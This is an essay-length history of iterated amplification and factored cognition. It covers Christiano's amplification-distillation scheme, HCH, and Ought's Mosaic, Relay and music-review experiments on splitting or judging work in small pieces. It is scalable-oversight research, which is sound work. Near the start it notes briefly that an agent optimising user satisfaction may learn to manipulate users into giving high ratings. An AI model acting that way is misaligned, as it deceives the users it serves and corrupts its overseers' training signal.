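# Why iterated amplification and factored cognition experiments stalled

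## What iterated amplification claims and what an experiment could test

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training an AI system to do work that people can neither do themselves nor reliably check. A person splits a hard question into easier subquestions, gives those to copies of a weak assistant, and combines the answers. A new assistant then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with the better assistant. Paul Christiano had been writing about versions of the idea since at least January 2016, and in 2018, at the AI company OpenAI, he and two colleagues developed it into a training method that worked on toy problems. For harder problems, the proposal depends on the claim that difficult questions can be split into pieces that someone can solve without seeing the whole. Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, tested that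 claim with human participants between 2018 and 2020 and then moved on to other work.

### Tasks that nobody can check

A learning system needs a training signal that measures how well it did. A program can compute the score in a game of Go, and a person can judge driving or photograph labels. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses the remaining tasks, those "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or guarding a large computer network. One person can't do these tasks or take in enough to judge an agent that does. The paper gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A model could learn to imitate human opinions about the designs, but those opinions may be far from the best answer. It could also learn from how real transit systems turn out, but each new data point would take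 ten years to arrive.

Developers who can't directly measure long-term benefit to society tend to use a proxy such as user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and roughly correlated with it. But an agent that optimizes hard enough for user satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* describes the same problem for people asking questions. Someone who wants to know which causes to support can't easily check whether the answer they get is good.

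### One round, step by step

Christiano and Amodei, who announced the method for OpenAI, described it as a way for people to supervise such tasks indirectly. People take small steps that they understand, and training builds the rest out of those steps. Call the person H and the assistant after n rounds A[n]. A round then goes like this:

1. H receives a question and writes a subquestion whose answer would help.
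2. A copy of A[n] answers. H reads the answer, writes another subquestion, and carries on for a fixed number of turns.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. Many such pairs of question and final answer become training data, from which A[n+1] learns to give the answer straight from the question.

The consulting is amplification and the training is distillation, so that

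$$A[n+1] = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H, A[n])).$$

Having the human, H, work through every training question would cost too much, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers, and used that model in place of H for most questions.

A[0] answers at random, so H gets no help from it, and A[1] learns to answer roughly as H would alone. In the next round H consults copies of A[1], which act as fast imitations of H. A[2] therefore learns to answer like a person with assistants, and A[3] like a person whose assistants have assistants of their own. If distillation were perfect, A[n] would match a tree of people with n − 1 levels below the person at the top, without anyone having to assemble that tree. Christiano and colleagues regard splitting questions into parts as a training aid that the trained model need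 not reproduce, and they allow that the model may learn shortcuts that treat the question as a whole.

The method is closely related to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, in which a search that uses the neural network finds better moves than the network would find unaided, and the network learns to predict them. In Go, the rules determine who won, but iterated amplification has no such outside standard. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H picks subquestions and weighs the answers to them. The scheme therefore needs a person, and its success depends heavily on how well people can split questions up.

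Christiano had already named the end point of this process in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), first posted in January 2016. In the post, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. This endless tree is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", and A[n] would approach it if distillation were perfect and n grew without limit. Nobody can build HCH, because it would take infinitely many training steps, but it is useful as a definition. Christiano thought it was the best available way to say precisely what "a human's enlightened judgment" would be, though he acknowledged that it has many problems.

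The definition works only if the chain of questions ends. If Hugh answers what he can and passes on only smaller questions, answers come back up the chain, but if he passes every question on unchanged, no one ever answers it. In the comments under the post, Christiano accepted that when the chain never ends, HCH is not uniquely defined, because several different answering machines fit the description. Some of them may be bad, and someone would have to do extra work to rule those out.

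### Trust and power

Iterated amplification has to meet two separate conditions, which the literature sometimes conflates. First, the system must still do what H wants, even though H sits at the top of a tree with perhaps thousands of steps beneath and each distillation could give the model habits that H would not endorse. Second, the tree, or the model that learns from it, must be as capable as systems trained in other ways, for instance by rewarding them for results. A trustworthy system that does much worse than its rivals would probably lose out to them.

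By definition, an HCH built from a particular prediction algorithm can't be more capable than that algorithm, but Christiano wrote that he did not know whether it would be equally capable. His intuition was that it could probably match the algorithm if the model maximised H's evaluation of its answers, but probably not if the model only predicted H. He also saw a conflict between the two requirements, because a more guarded person makes the system less capable and more likely to reflect that person's interests.

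The human experiments tested how capable a tree of volunteers could be. They could show little about whether a trained model would stay trustworthy, because volunteers who sincerely want to get the answer right are trustworthy from the start. Ought later added participants whose job was to mislead, which made it possible to test one part of the trust question, whether bad answers get caught.

### Thinking in pieces

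Ought calls the underlying idea factored cognition. Its *Factored Cognition* defines this as solving difficult problems through small and mostly context-free contributions from people "who don't know the big picture", and explains it with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes at a computer, you can look up facts and weigh a few considerations, but you can't answer a question from a field of physics you have never heard of. You could do a lot more if, during those 15 minutes, you could delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, each with 15 minutes of their own but so fast that you got the answers at once. If every copy also had 100 copies, you could do more still, and it is an open question whether there would be anything you couldn't do.

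The factored cognition hypothesis is that a large enough tree of short, isolated contributions can do essentially any important thinking task. In its modest form, the tree can match what one person could do with plenty of time. Iterated amplification eventually depends on a more ambitious form, in which the tree keeps improving as it grows and outperforms every individual.

Because each worker is isolated, subquestions must be self-contained. Suppose a family is choosing between two flats, and the family member at the top of the tree sends out the subquestions. A worker who sees only the lease and a heating bill can answer "What does the flat on Mill Road cost per month, heating included?" without knowing anything about the family or the other flat. "How long does a six-year-old need to walk from Mill Road to the primary school?" is also self-contained, but "Is the location right for us?"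 is not, because the answer depends on the family's needs. Information can also be lost when a question is split up. The worker with the heating bill may notice that it carries the name of the third tenant in a year, but won't mention it because nobody asked about tenants.

This is factored generation, because the tree produces the answer. If an estate agent instead recommended the Mill Road flat and said it was cheaper, the family would only have to decide whether to believe the claim. They could split up that task too, with one worker checking the agent's figure against the lease and another checking whether the bill covers the whole winter. That is factored evaluation. In the distillation step, factored generation trains the next model to imitate the tree's answers, while factored evaluation uses the tree's verdicts as a reward, so the model learns to produce answers the tree approves.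 Christiano and colleagues used imitation in 2018 but suspected that many important applications would need rewards. Evaluation is attractive because the expert can find the answer by any means, including leaps that no tree would make, and the tree only has to tell good work from bad.

A tree of tiny steps can run any program. Ought (2018) described Affable, a prototype command-line program in which people answer questions recursively and the software reuses their earlier steps. Derek Elkins, who wrote it, used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language that can express any computation. After people had worked through two small examples, the stored steps were enough to evaluate every later expression automatically. This does not show whether people with a few minutes each can come up with the right program for a hard question.

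### What a tree costs

If each question leads to b subquestions and the tree has d levels below the root question, the number of workspaces (one person, one subquestion, one screen) is

$$N = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1} - 1}{b - 1}.$$

A tree with two subquestions per question and ten levels of subquestions has 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 workspaces. At ten minutes each, they take 20,470 minutes, or about 341 hours, to answer a single root question, and trees with other shapes do no better.

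| Subquestions per question | Levels below the root | Time per workspace | Workspaces | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10 minutes | 15 | 2.5 hours |
| 2 | 10 | 10 minutes | 2,047 | 341 hours |
| 100 | 1 | 15 minutes | 101 | 25 hours |
| 100 | 2 | 15 minutes | 10,101 | 2,525 hours |
| 10 | 9 | 1 day | 1,111,111,111 | about 3 million years |

The two rows with 100 subquestions come from Ought's thought experiment, with one and two generations of assistants. The last row comes from an exchange under the HCH post, where a commenter asked what ten levels of people could do if each person had a day and ten queries. paulfchristiano guessed that such a tree might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic, and no experiment will settle that disagreement.

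Ought paid its contractors $25 an hour in 2019. At that wage, the 2,047-workspace tree costs about $8,500 per question, and even twenty questions cost about $170,000. Iterated amplification avoids this expense through distillation. The same ten levels correspond to A[11], and at each of the eleven rounds a training question needs one stint by H (or by the model that predicts H) and two calls to the current assistant. The work per question in each round stays constant as the imitated tree gets deeper. Experiments with people can't use distillation, but they can prune the tree. Ought did this with oracles, participants with full background information and unlimited time who directly answer the subquestions from which the experimenters would learn least. Using an oracle assumes that ordinary participants could have handled everything below that point in the tree.

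### What people can stand in for

Human participants made sense in 2018 because the models of the time could not do the work. The 2018 experiments at OpenAI used a hand-written algorithm in place of H, and Christiano and colleagues said their results gave no evidence on whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an essay in Distill, argued generally for closer collaboration between social scientists and machine-learning researchers on the human side of such questions, particularly for tasks that machine learning could not yet handle. Ought planned to run the scheme with people first and then gradually automate their work, according to its *What we do and why* (2019).

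People can stand in for a capable future model in the respects that matter most for the hypothesis. They read ordinary language, have common sense, and can write a sensible subquestion or notice a silly answer. They are a poor substitute in other ways. The tree in the theory consists of copies of one H, whereas an experiment uses many different people, so a wrong answer may come from splitting the question or from one participant who was bad at the task. A copied model starts every workspace fresh, but people get tired, improve with practice, and remember recent workspaces, which may belong to the same tree. And nobody can distil a group of people into one fast person, so the experiment has to do all the work of the full tree, which the method is meant to avoid.

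The last difference also changes what counts as success. For training purposes, Christiano and colleagues require only that splitting the work help "at all". If ten assistants together do 10 per cent better than one, their answers are a usable training signal, even if the arrangement is inefficient. The assistants can work one after another, and they avoid the interpersonal problems of a human team. In an experiment with people, a gain of that size is nearly undetectable. Distinguishing 55 per cent accuracy from 50 per cent with ordinary statistical confidence takes around 1,500 questions in each condition, which comes to some 3,900 hours of work even with the 15-workspace tree in the table. Ought mostly aimed for a much larger effect that would be easier to detect, in which a group of people with minutes each would match one person with hours. That is a harder test than a single round of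 training has to pass, but it is closer to what the method must eventually achieve to be competitive.

Some of the confusion can be removed with the right comparison. In its first progress report Ought planned to set truly isolated participants against one person who does the entire breakdown alone, which would separate the difficulty of splitting a question from the difficulty of working without context. Even so, the evidence from people is lopsided. If a crowd of strangers, with all their handicaps, solved hard problems in ten-minute pieces, there would be good reason to expect that copies of an equally able model could do it too. If they failed, the fault could lie in several places, and there are four serious candidates for why the work stalled:

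- The idea is flawed, because hard thinking depends on an understanding that builds up in one mind and does not survive being cut into pieces.
- Groups of people were too slow, too expensive and too uneven a test bed to produce trees large enough to show anything either way.
- The language models of the time were too weak to take over the splitting and answering, so the loop of amplification and distillation could never start on real questions.
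- The organisations' priorities changed, and the people who might have continued the experiments went to work on something else.

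## Answering exam questions in pieces: Ought's Mosaic sessions of 2018

Ought started with questions that its participants could have answered alone. In late 2018, small groups met online for an hour at a time to work on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, by passing one another pieces of each problem. They used Mosaic, a web app that showed each person one small part of the work, usually for 90 seconds. The sessions gave a first rough measure of how much extra work the splitting requires.

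### How a question moved through Mosaic

Two contractors, Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber, built the first version of Mosaic in the spring and summer of 2018. It let people create and edit trees of questions and answers, but it could not distribute work among several users. As of July, Ought had tried it only informally, with one user at a time.

The unit of work is the workspace, which holds a question, a space for subquestions and their answers, and a place for the reply. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates it with a multiplication. A worker sees the question "What is 351 * 5019?" She asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. Finally, she asks for the sum of those two numbers and 5,019, gets 1,761,669, and submits it as her reply. Each subquestion opens a similar workspace for somebody else, who can also ask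 subquestions.

A reading question also comes with a passage, and copying it into every subquestion would give every worker the whole text to read. Mosaic therefore used pointers, short labels that stand for pieces of text. A worker could pass a pointer along without reading the text, or open it to read. Mosaic created a pointer automatically whenever a user put text in square brackets. Suppose a question asks why the narrator of a story mentions a locked piano. One person could ask "What happens in [paragraph 4]?" and "How does the narrator feel about her father in [paragraph 2]?", and the people answering would not need the rest of the story.

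Experiments with human workers need a rule for the time a worker spends waiting for an answer. If the clock keeps running, the whole tree has to finish within the time limit of the person at the top. If the clock stops, workers get extra time to think while they wait, which the limit was supposed to prevent. Ought preferred to stop the clock and give the workspace to a different person when the answer arrived. The new person doesn't know what the previous worker was thinking, so anything important has to be written down.

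Ought first planned to have a human manager hand out the work. This proved harder than expected, and in the second half of 2018 another contractor, Zak Miller, added the features that made group sessions workable, which Ought described in its next progress update:

- A scheduler kept two people from working in the same workspace, spread the effort evenly over the root questions, and had subquestions finished before the questions above them.
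- Each workspace had a time budget. Working there used it up, and a person who asked a subquestion could pass on part of what was left.
- Character limits capped how much text could enter and leave a workspace.
- Oracles, the fully informed participants who keep a tree small, answered some subquestions directly.

A time budget limits the size of the whole tree, however participants split the question. If the root question gets 60 minutes, the tree can have at most 40 turns of 90 seconds. Participants can use these turns for a few long chains of reasoning or many short ones, but each turn spent on one part of the passage leaves one fewer for the rest.

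### Seven sessions

Over two months Ought ran seven sessions with seven to ten participants each. Participants came from OpenAI, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI, and from similar organisations. They spent about 50 hours in total, including time discussing strategy and problems with the app. Six sessions used SAT reading questions. All but the last of the seven sessions had time limits, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

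In the second of the seven sessions, participants worked on five root questions, which produced five trees. They also discussed strategy in a chat during the session. Ought collected their suggestions in a feedback document, as it did for every session, and most of the improvements to Mosaic came from these suggestions. A separate list of strategies for splitting questions grew from one session to the next.

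Workers can't have been strictly isolated from one another in such a small group. Someone who worked the full hour in 90-second turns would have had 40 turns across only five trees, and would almost certainly have seen several workspaces from the same tree. A correct answer in these sessions would therefore have been weaker evidence for factored cognition than the same answer from 40 strangers who each had one turn.

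### What splitting the questions cost

Ought reported that participants using factored cognition needed at least one to two hours to answer a reading question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes. Since the sessions lasted an hour, the participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of those questions with more time.

Ought did not say whether the one to two hours were clock time or everyone's combined working time. If they were combined working time, splitting multiplied the work by at least 6 and perhaps by 24. If they were clock time, the factor could have been larger, because several people may have been working on the same question. Both ranges are round numbers, and Ought described no timed comparison behind them, so they are estimates by people who watched the sessions.

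Even the lower reading explains why the sessions stayed small. One to two hours of combined work is 40 to 80 turns of 90 seconds, for a question that one person could answer in the time it takes to drink a cup of coffee. The ten-level tree with two subquestions per question has 2,047 workspaces, which would take 51 hours at 90 seconds each. That is about as much time as all the participants together spent on the seven sessions, including the discussions.

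Some of this overhead comes with any division of labour. Each person has to read the question, work out what the person above wanted, and write something that makes sense to a stranger. Someone who reads the whole passage does this once. Mosaic also had no automation, so people had to redo recurring steps by hand.

Ought's remedy was to use oracles. In a tree with two subquestions per question, an oracle could answer one subquestion of each pair and leave the other to an ordinary participant. Ten levels of subquestions would then need 11 ordinary workspaces and 10 oracle answers instead of 2,047 workspaces. By following a single path from the root question to the bottom, the experimenters would learn whether people can split the questions along it.

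This saving depends on somebody judging in advance which parts of a problem are easy to split, so that the oracles can take those. That judgement is open to the same error that the experiment is meant to detect. An oracle who has read the whole passage may also give information that an isolated worker could not, such as a detail that nobody asked about but that the root question needs.

### Limits, rules and habits

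The time limit worked as intended, since nobody can build up a private understanding of a passage in 90 seconds. But it made participants frantic, and Ought suspected that the rush made the problem harder than necessary. Ought became more optimistic about limiting text instead, for example to 400 characters (about 70 words) in and out of each workspace, so that a person could think for as long as they liked, but only about a few sentences.

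A time limit restricts how much thinking one person does, while a character limit restricts how much context that person has, which is closer to Ought's own definition of factored cognition as "mostly context-free" work. In a talk from May of that year, Ought (2018) had argued that short messages make the work easier to automate and, in the long run, reduce some security risks, though it expected the right amount of text to be at least slightly more than its examples used. The sessions did little to settle which limit was better, because only one ran without a time limit and Ought reported no comparison of results. Its preference rested mostly on how the 90-second sessions had felt.

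In early internal trials, Ought asked users to hold back, for instance by not using all their time or not opening too many pointers. It later switched to "no holds barred" rules, which let participants do anything Mosaic allowed. This made participation simpler. It also made the conditions easier to state, because the software now set the limits.

Other choices could not be built into the software. For example, a participant whose part of the tree has time left over can keep looking for improvements or return the time to be used elsewhere. Either policy can work if everyone follows it, but the person who asked the subquestion has to know which one to expect. Participants proposed norms for such cases, but by the end of the seven sessions they did not consistently agree on them or follow them. This problem hardly arises in the imagined tree of copies, because each copy knows what the person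 above would want. A group of people has to develop that understanding through practice, so Ought decided it wanted a team whose members mostly stayed the same.

### Why Ought called the sessions exploratory

Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that its participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. But their progress had required practice on this specific kind of problem, and Ought thought the sessions had probably not reached the "hard core" of factored cognition.

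Ought used "exploratory experiments" to mean ones that help refine the apps, the strategies and the choice of questions, and that build intuition, without aiming for substantial evidence for or against the idea. It expected its work to stay exploratory for at least a few more months. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, later explained on a forum that the experiments were meant to get good feedback on the setup and had changed a lot from week to week. He defended using small groups of people who knew the research background, because it is easy to run many participants through work that is uninformative about the question of interest. He thought it would have been a mistake to stop refining at any point and scale up. He wrote that the biggest recent change was a switch from splitting up the work of answering questions to splitting up the work of judging answers.

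This was a reasonable way to begin, but it limits what anyone can conclude. Unfinished questions are poor evidence against factored cognition when participants ran out of time. Ought believed that more time would have been enough, but that was a forecast. In July, Ought had planned to compare isolated participants with one person doing the whole breakdown, but it reported no result, so nobody can say how much of the overhead came from isolation.

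The SAT reading questions were also less demanding than the challenge problems Ought had proposed in its May talk. Those problems seemed likely to be too hard for a tree of short tasks. They included exercises from the middle of a mathematics textbook, which require concepts a reader would normally have built up over weeks. An educated adult can answer an SAT reading question within minutes without learning any new concepts. Participants could also rely on their own command of English at every step. Ought had pointed out in the talk that this kind of help doesn't scale, because a system meant to exceed its human teachers can't depend on abilities they already have. It would need explicit procedures for working out what sentences mean, which are much harder to write down than the answer to any one question. Ought planned to move its participants towards such fine-grained procedures over time.

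The sessions could have shown that people cannot answer even easy questions by splitting them into pieces, but they did not. They provide very little evidence either way about hard questions.

### Patchwork and Affable

While volunteers worked in Mosaic, Ought developed separate command-line programs to get the underlying concepts right. By July 2018 it thought it should perhaps have done this before building a web app, since it expected to rewrite large parts of Mosaic.

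Ben Weinstein-Raun wrote the first of these programs, Ought's *Patchwork*, in Python. According to its documentation, a user can take four actions: ask a subquestion, write on a scratchpad, open a pointer, or reply. Answers arrive behind closed pointers, so a user can use the answer to one question in the next without seeing it. When a screen comes up that a user has already dealt with, Patchwork repeats the earlier action instead of prompting for a new one.

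This reuse assumes that a person is a pure function, meaning that the same screen always leads to the same action. It also requires screens to match exactly. Ought noted that if Patchwork had time or work budgets, it would find far fewer matches, because screens that differed only in the remaining budget would count as different. One proposed fix was to show budgets only to the nearest power of ten. Exact matching suits tasks that repeat the same small step, such as checking whether a list is in order. It would probably have saved little work on SAT passages, because two people rarely phrase a subquestion in the same words.

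Elkins wrote Affable, the successor to Patchwork, in the programming language Haskell. For his lambda-calculus demonstration he used question-answering to carry out the steps of the CEK machine, a standard procedure for evaluating such expressions. The two examples he worked through were:

$$(\lambda x.x)(\lambda y.y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\lambda x.\lambda y.x)(\lambda w.w)(\lambda z.z)$$

In the first, a function that returns its input receives another such function and returns it, λy.y. In the second, a function takes two inputs and returns the first, λw.w. According to Ought, the stored steps then covered even exponentiation, with numbers encoded as functions, and expressions that loop forever. Elkins checked the steps by printing them as code and reading the code.

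Two examples are enough because the procedure has only a few kinds of step. At each step, the current expression is a variable, a function, or a function applied to something, and the machine must keep track of what to do with the result. Pointers hide the details, so a person who handles each kind of step once has handled it for every expression. The second example probably matters because the machine has to search past the most recent input, y, to find x, which never happens in the first.

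The demonstration shows that the system is general, but it is no evidence that people are good at splitting questions. Elkins already knew the CEK machine, so no group of strangers had to work it out in 90-second turns. Ought had made the same distinction in its May talk, saying that if the framework can't solve a problem, it is because it can't come up with the right program by combining short tasks, not because it can't run that program. Nobody had a ready-made program for answering questions about a reading passage, so Mosaic's participants had to invent one as they went along.

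## Programming in ten-minute turns: the Relay experiment of 2018

Ought ran a looser experiment called Relay during the same months as Mosaic, which required participants to break every question into a tree. In Relay, participants decided for themselves how to divide the work. Between September and November 2018, about a hundred volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns, each taking over from the previous person. They started 40 puzzles and solved four.

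### A chain in place of a tree

The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on amplification. He had been reading Christiano's blog and thought amplification would make a good game. In his version, the first player receives an email with a hard programming problem and has ten minutes to write an email to the next player, and so on until somebody finds the answer. He imagined players keeping a list of tasks at the top of the message. Someone who saw three possible approaches would add a task to look into each one and write a summary, then another to read the summaries and pursue the best approach. He didn't know how much slower this would be than ordinary work. He guessed that building the visible part of an app would take less than twice as long, because the order of the steps is obvious. But he doubted that any number of copies of himself, working in ten-minute turns,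 could translate a complicated English sentence into good French.

Ben Goldhaber, a contractor for Ought, built the web app and ran the experiment. Players had a shared document for notes and an editor for code, and the app ended each turn after ten minutes. The first player saw only the problem, and each later player also saw what earlier players had left. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require some mathematical insight and a working program. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The site checks answers automatically, so nobody had to judge whether a chain of players had succeeded.

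Ought wanted to see which strategies people would come up with if the software did not impose any structure. Without that structure, Relay tested isolation much less strictly than Mosaic did. A worker in a tree sees one subquestion and doesn't need to know the root question. Relay's players all saw the root question and could read all the work so far, so they had plenty of context but very little time to absorb it. They also had to work one after another, whereas different people can work on separate branches of a tree at the same time.

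A chain has a further problem, which is that the reading piles up. If a turn lasts T minutes, the problem takes s minutes to read, and each earlier player has left notes that take g minutes to read, then the player in position k has

$$T - s - g(k-1)$$

minutes for new work. Take ten-minute turns, two minutes to read the problem and half a minute for each person's notes (the last two numbers are invented). The seventeenth player then spends the entire turn reading. The sixteen players before that have done 68 minutes of new work between them, and the chain will never get any more, however many people join, unless somebody shortens the notes. This is roughly what happened to one player, who later recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read.

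### Four problems solved

Ought's progress report from late 2018 counted 98 people who signed up and 281 attempts on 40 problems. At ten minutes each, the attempts add up to about 47 hours. The team's longer write-up in 2020 gives 103 programmers and 48 hours. Neither explains the difference, but a few people joining after the first count could account for it. Both report four solved problems.

The team expected each problem to take one of its players 20 to 90 minutes working alone, so one person would need roughly 13 to 60 hours for all 40. The volunteers together spent about that much time and finished a tenth of the problems.

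That comparison makes Relay look worse than it was, because each problem got little time. The average problem got seven turns, or 70 minutes. Fifteen of the 40 got fewer than five turns, or at most 40 minutes, and a lone programmer might well have been stuck at that point too. According to the write-up, the hours spent on each problem shouldn't be compared with solo times, since most of the chains stopped before anyone had an answer.

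Some chains did make cumulative progress. On a problem called Prize Strings, players built on one another's work and had the correct answer after three attempts. Seven people improved a mathematically heavy solution to Empty Chairs without finishing it. A Scoop of Blancmange took 13 attempts and ended with an answer off by one in the eighth decimal place, which counts as unsolved.

### Forty-one players and one line of code

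The 41 players in the longest chain spent a total of about 6.8 hours on one problem, between 4.5 and 20 times as long as the team expected one person to need. The problem, Project Euler's *Step Numbers*, concerns numbers whose neighbouring digits always differ by one, such as 45656. It asks how many of these below 10⁴⁰ contain every digit from 0 to 9.

There may be trillions of candidates, too many to list in practice. A program can instead build the numbers digit by digit and keep track of only three things: the latest digit, how many digits are still to come, and which digits have already appeared. Stephan Brumme's *Problem 178* (2017) stores the digits that have appeared in a bitmask, a set of ten yes-or-no switches, one for each digit. A completed number counts if all ten switches are on. There are then 1,024 × 10 × 40 = 409,600 situations to work through, and his program finishes in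 under a hundredth of a second.

The chain's program also used a bitmask, but one line failed to set the bit for the first digit. As a result, the program misses only the numbers that start with 9 and never return to it. A number that starts with 5, for example, must reach both 0 and 9 to contain every digit. Because it moves one digit at a time, it has to pass through 5 again on the way from one to the other, which sets the missing bit. The same is true of every first digit from 1 to 8. The program would therefore return a plausible total that is too low, with no sign of an error.

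A small test would have exposed the error. Exactly one number below 10¹⁰ is of the required kind, 9876543210, because the only other way to step through all ten digits once starts with a zero. A program with this fault would answer 0 instead of 1. But each player had only ten minutes to understand the problem, the method and the code, and then think of such a test. The bug was still there when the last player finished. The team thought it had probably contributed to the failure, but this can't be confirmed because no player got the program to the right answer.

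Code is hard to write in a chain because everyone who comes later inherits any early mistake. In a tree, the person at the top could have asked two workers to count the cases below 10¹⁰, one by hand and one by running the program, without telling either of them about the bigger problem. Relay's players were free to set up checks like this, so it is hard to blame the format alone, but it did give each person a strong incentive to use their ten minutes on something other than checking a stranger's code.

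### What helped the next player

Players began to develop their own habits of adding labels in square brackets and striking out text so that the next person could quickly see which parts of the document to read. On a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, where the notes had become a mess, some players spent their turns tidying them and writing down what to do next.

Ought picked out three practices that seemed to help:

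- Spend part of the turn preparing the next one, by simplifying the notes and restating the problem in plainer terms.
- Write tests that check whether the solution to a subproblem is correct.
- Keep a list of tasks, and mark which ones are ready to start and which are still too vague.

The player who had struggled with ten-page documents made the most progress when there was a clear next step. On one problem about prime numbers, the chain needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Relay worked best when a player had isolated the kind of self-contained subquestion that a tree requires from the start. Debugging was usually not self-contained work, because it required understanding both the problem and the program.

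Goldhaber similarly thought that anyone inventing a strategy should first decide what each part will return to the person who asked for it. He also wanted software that let one player hide details from the next, since the hardest part of opening a large document was knowing where to look.

This advice was based on the impressions of people who had watched the chains. Ought did not compare chains that followed it with chains that didn't, and wrote at the time that it had not learned anything substantial about which strategies were most promising.

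### Why so little follows

The players varied widely in skill, and some could not have solved Project Euler problems alone with unlimited time, so a chain could fail for reasons unrelated to splitting the work. Most were also new to the task. Ought found that people needed several attempts before they stopped trying to make as much progress as possible themselves and started making the next person's job easier, but most volunteers worked on only a few problems, while a smaller group did much of the work. Because the players were largely strangers, they could not be confident that the code they inherited was sound.

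There was also no control group. The 20 to 90 minutes was an estimate, and nobody gave the same problems to similar programmers working alone. That would have taken another 13 to 60 hours, about as long as the experiment. Without that comparison, the write-up concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" than one person at this kind of problem, though its opening summary states the inefficiency as a finding.

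Ought's first response was to switch to small, fixed teams, whose members could learn to work together and would know whose code they were reading. It published no results from them and later decided not to continue Relay for the time being. When a reader asked Goldhaber what the experiment had taught him about factored cognition, he said it had not been particularly informative. The groups had found the problems hard, and he couldn't tell whether this was because of the problems, the teams or the software. If the groups had found them easy, he said, the next step might have been competitions between teams to develop the best strategies.

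This seems right to me only as far as the large claim goes.

The experiment better supports a narrower result. About a hundred willing programmers, working without training in turns of ten minutes each, rarely finished a medium-sized puzzle, in large part because they spent so much time catching up on earlier work.

### One forecast and one recollection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had predicted much of this. Before anyone had played, he replied to Shlegeris's proposal in a Facebook comment, which he reposted in 2022. Shlegeris's example was a puzzle about cube numbers, which he was 75 per cent confident he could solve alone in five hours. Shah thought ten-minute turns made that nearly impossible. He wrote that explaining something difficult is hard even between two copies of the same person, and much harder between different people. He expected the work to take more than 50 times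 as long, which is over 250 hours, or 1,500 players. He suspected that the puzzle would never be solved unless one of the players was an expert who could do it in under ten minutes. He added that he had not accounted for clever strategies players might invent, though he thought those would take a long time to appear.

Shlegeris had proposed a much easier problem for the first game, meant to take 45 minutes. Shah was more hopeful about problems of that length, because a player could explain the approach within a turn. But he still thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four, work out the answer from the problem statement, and leave the later players to write the code.

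The outcome supports his reasoning more than his numbers. Players lost much of their time to explanations, and useful habits were slow to form. But the longest chain had 41 players, and all the chains together used less than a fifth of the 250 hours, so Relay never came close to testing the 50-fold slowdown. He gave no figure for shorter problems that Relay's result of four out of 40 could confirm or refute. Shah didn't think the result settled whether decomposition works, and said in 2022 that he would have been significantly more optimistic about turns of 30 minutes.

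John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who considers decomposition a dead end, gave a less reliable account of Relay in 2022. He described five-minute turns, though he said he wasn't certain of the length, and the turns actually lasted ten. He also recalled Christiano telling him in the summer of 2019 about an upcoming Ought experiment, and asking what the fallback plan was for when it failed. By then Relay had been over for more than half a year. He may have been thinking of a later Ought experiment or got the year wrong. Either way, his expectation of failure can't count as a forecast of Relay the way Shah's does.

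Wentworth's description of the play came from a participant, who said that the shared document was mostly useless, that people kept repeating each other's work, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched the official write-up. The write-up does describe messy notes and time lost in catching up, but it also shows players building on earlier work in Prize Strings, Empty Chairs and A Scoop of Blancmange.

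Neither of the team's accounts mentions a lone solver, although one would be consistent with the fact that a small group did much of the work. If the participant remembered correctly, passing work along produced fewer than four solutions, and a strong player could finish at least some of the puzzles alone in ten minutes.

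## Judging honest and malicious experts: the music-review experiments of 2019

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation, in which participants judged answers instead of producing them. For example, rather than list the nouns in a sentence, a participant would choose between two candidate answers, such as "dog" and "cat". Ought ran most of these experiments on short texts, such as music reviews, that the judges could not read in full.

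### Why Ought stopped asking for answers

Ought gave four reasons for the switch. One was that if experts can already answer a question well, there is little point in rebuilding their ability out of small pieces. Ought was thinking mainly of machine-learning systems trained end to end, which learn to go straight from question to answer. It wanted to use such systems unchanged, as long as someone could tell whether their answers were good.

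Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one. Ought's example was sudoku, where anyone can confirm a completed grid much faster than they could have filled it in. But sudoku is a favourable case, because the grid contains everything the checker needs. A judge can't verify a claim like "The reviewer admires this album" from the sentence alone, and a judge who can't read the review has to get the evidence from someone else. The experiments had to test whether checking is still easier under those conditions.

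Ought also found that factored generation needed extremely large trees for any task of interesting complexity. Oracles could shrink the trees, but somebody had to choose which branches to leave to ordinary participants. Ought considered giving that choice to an adversary, who would win by finding a place where the decomposition failed. This design was already close to a contest between two experts in front of a judge, so Ought adopted that format.

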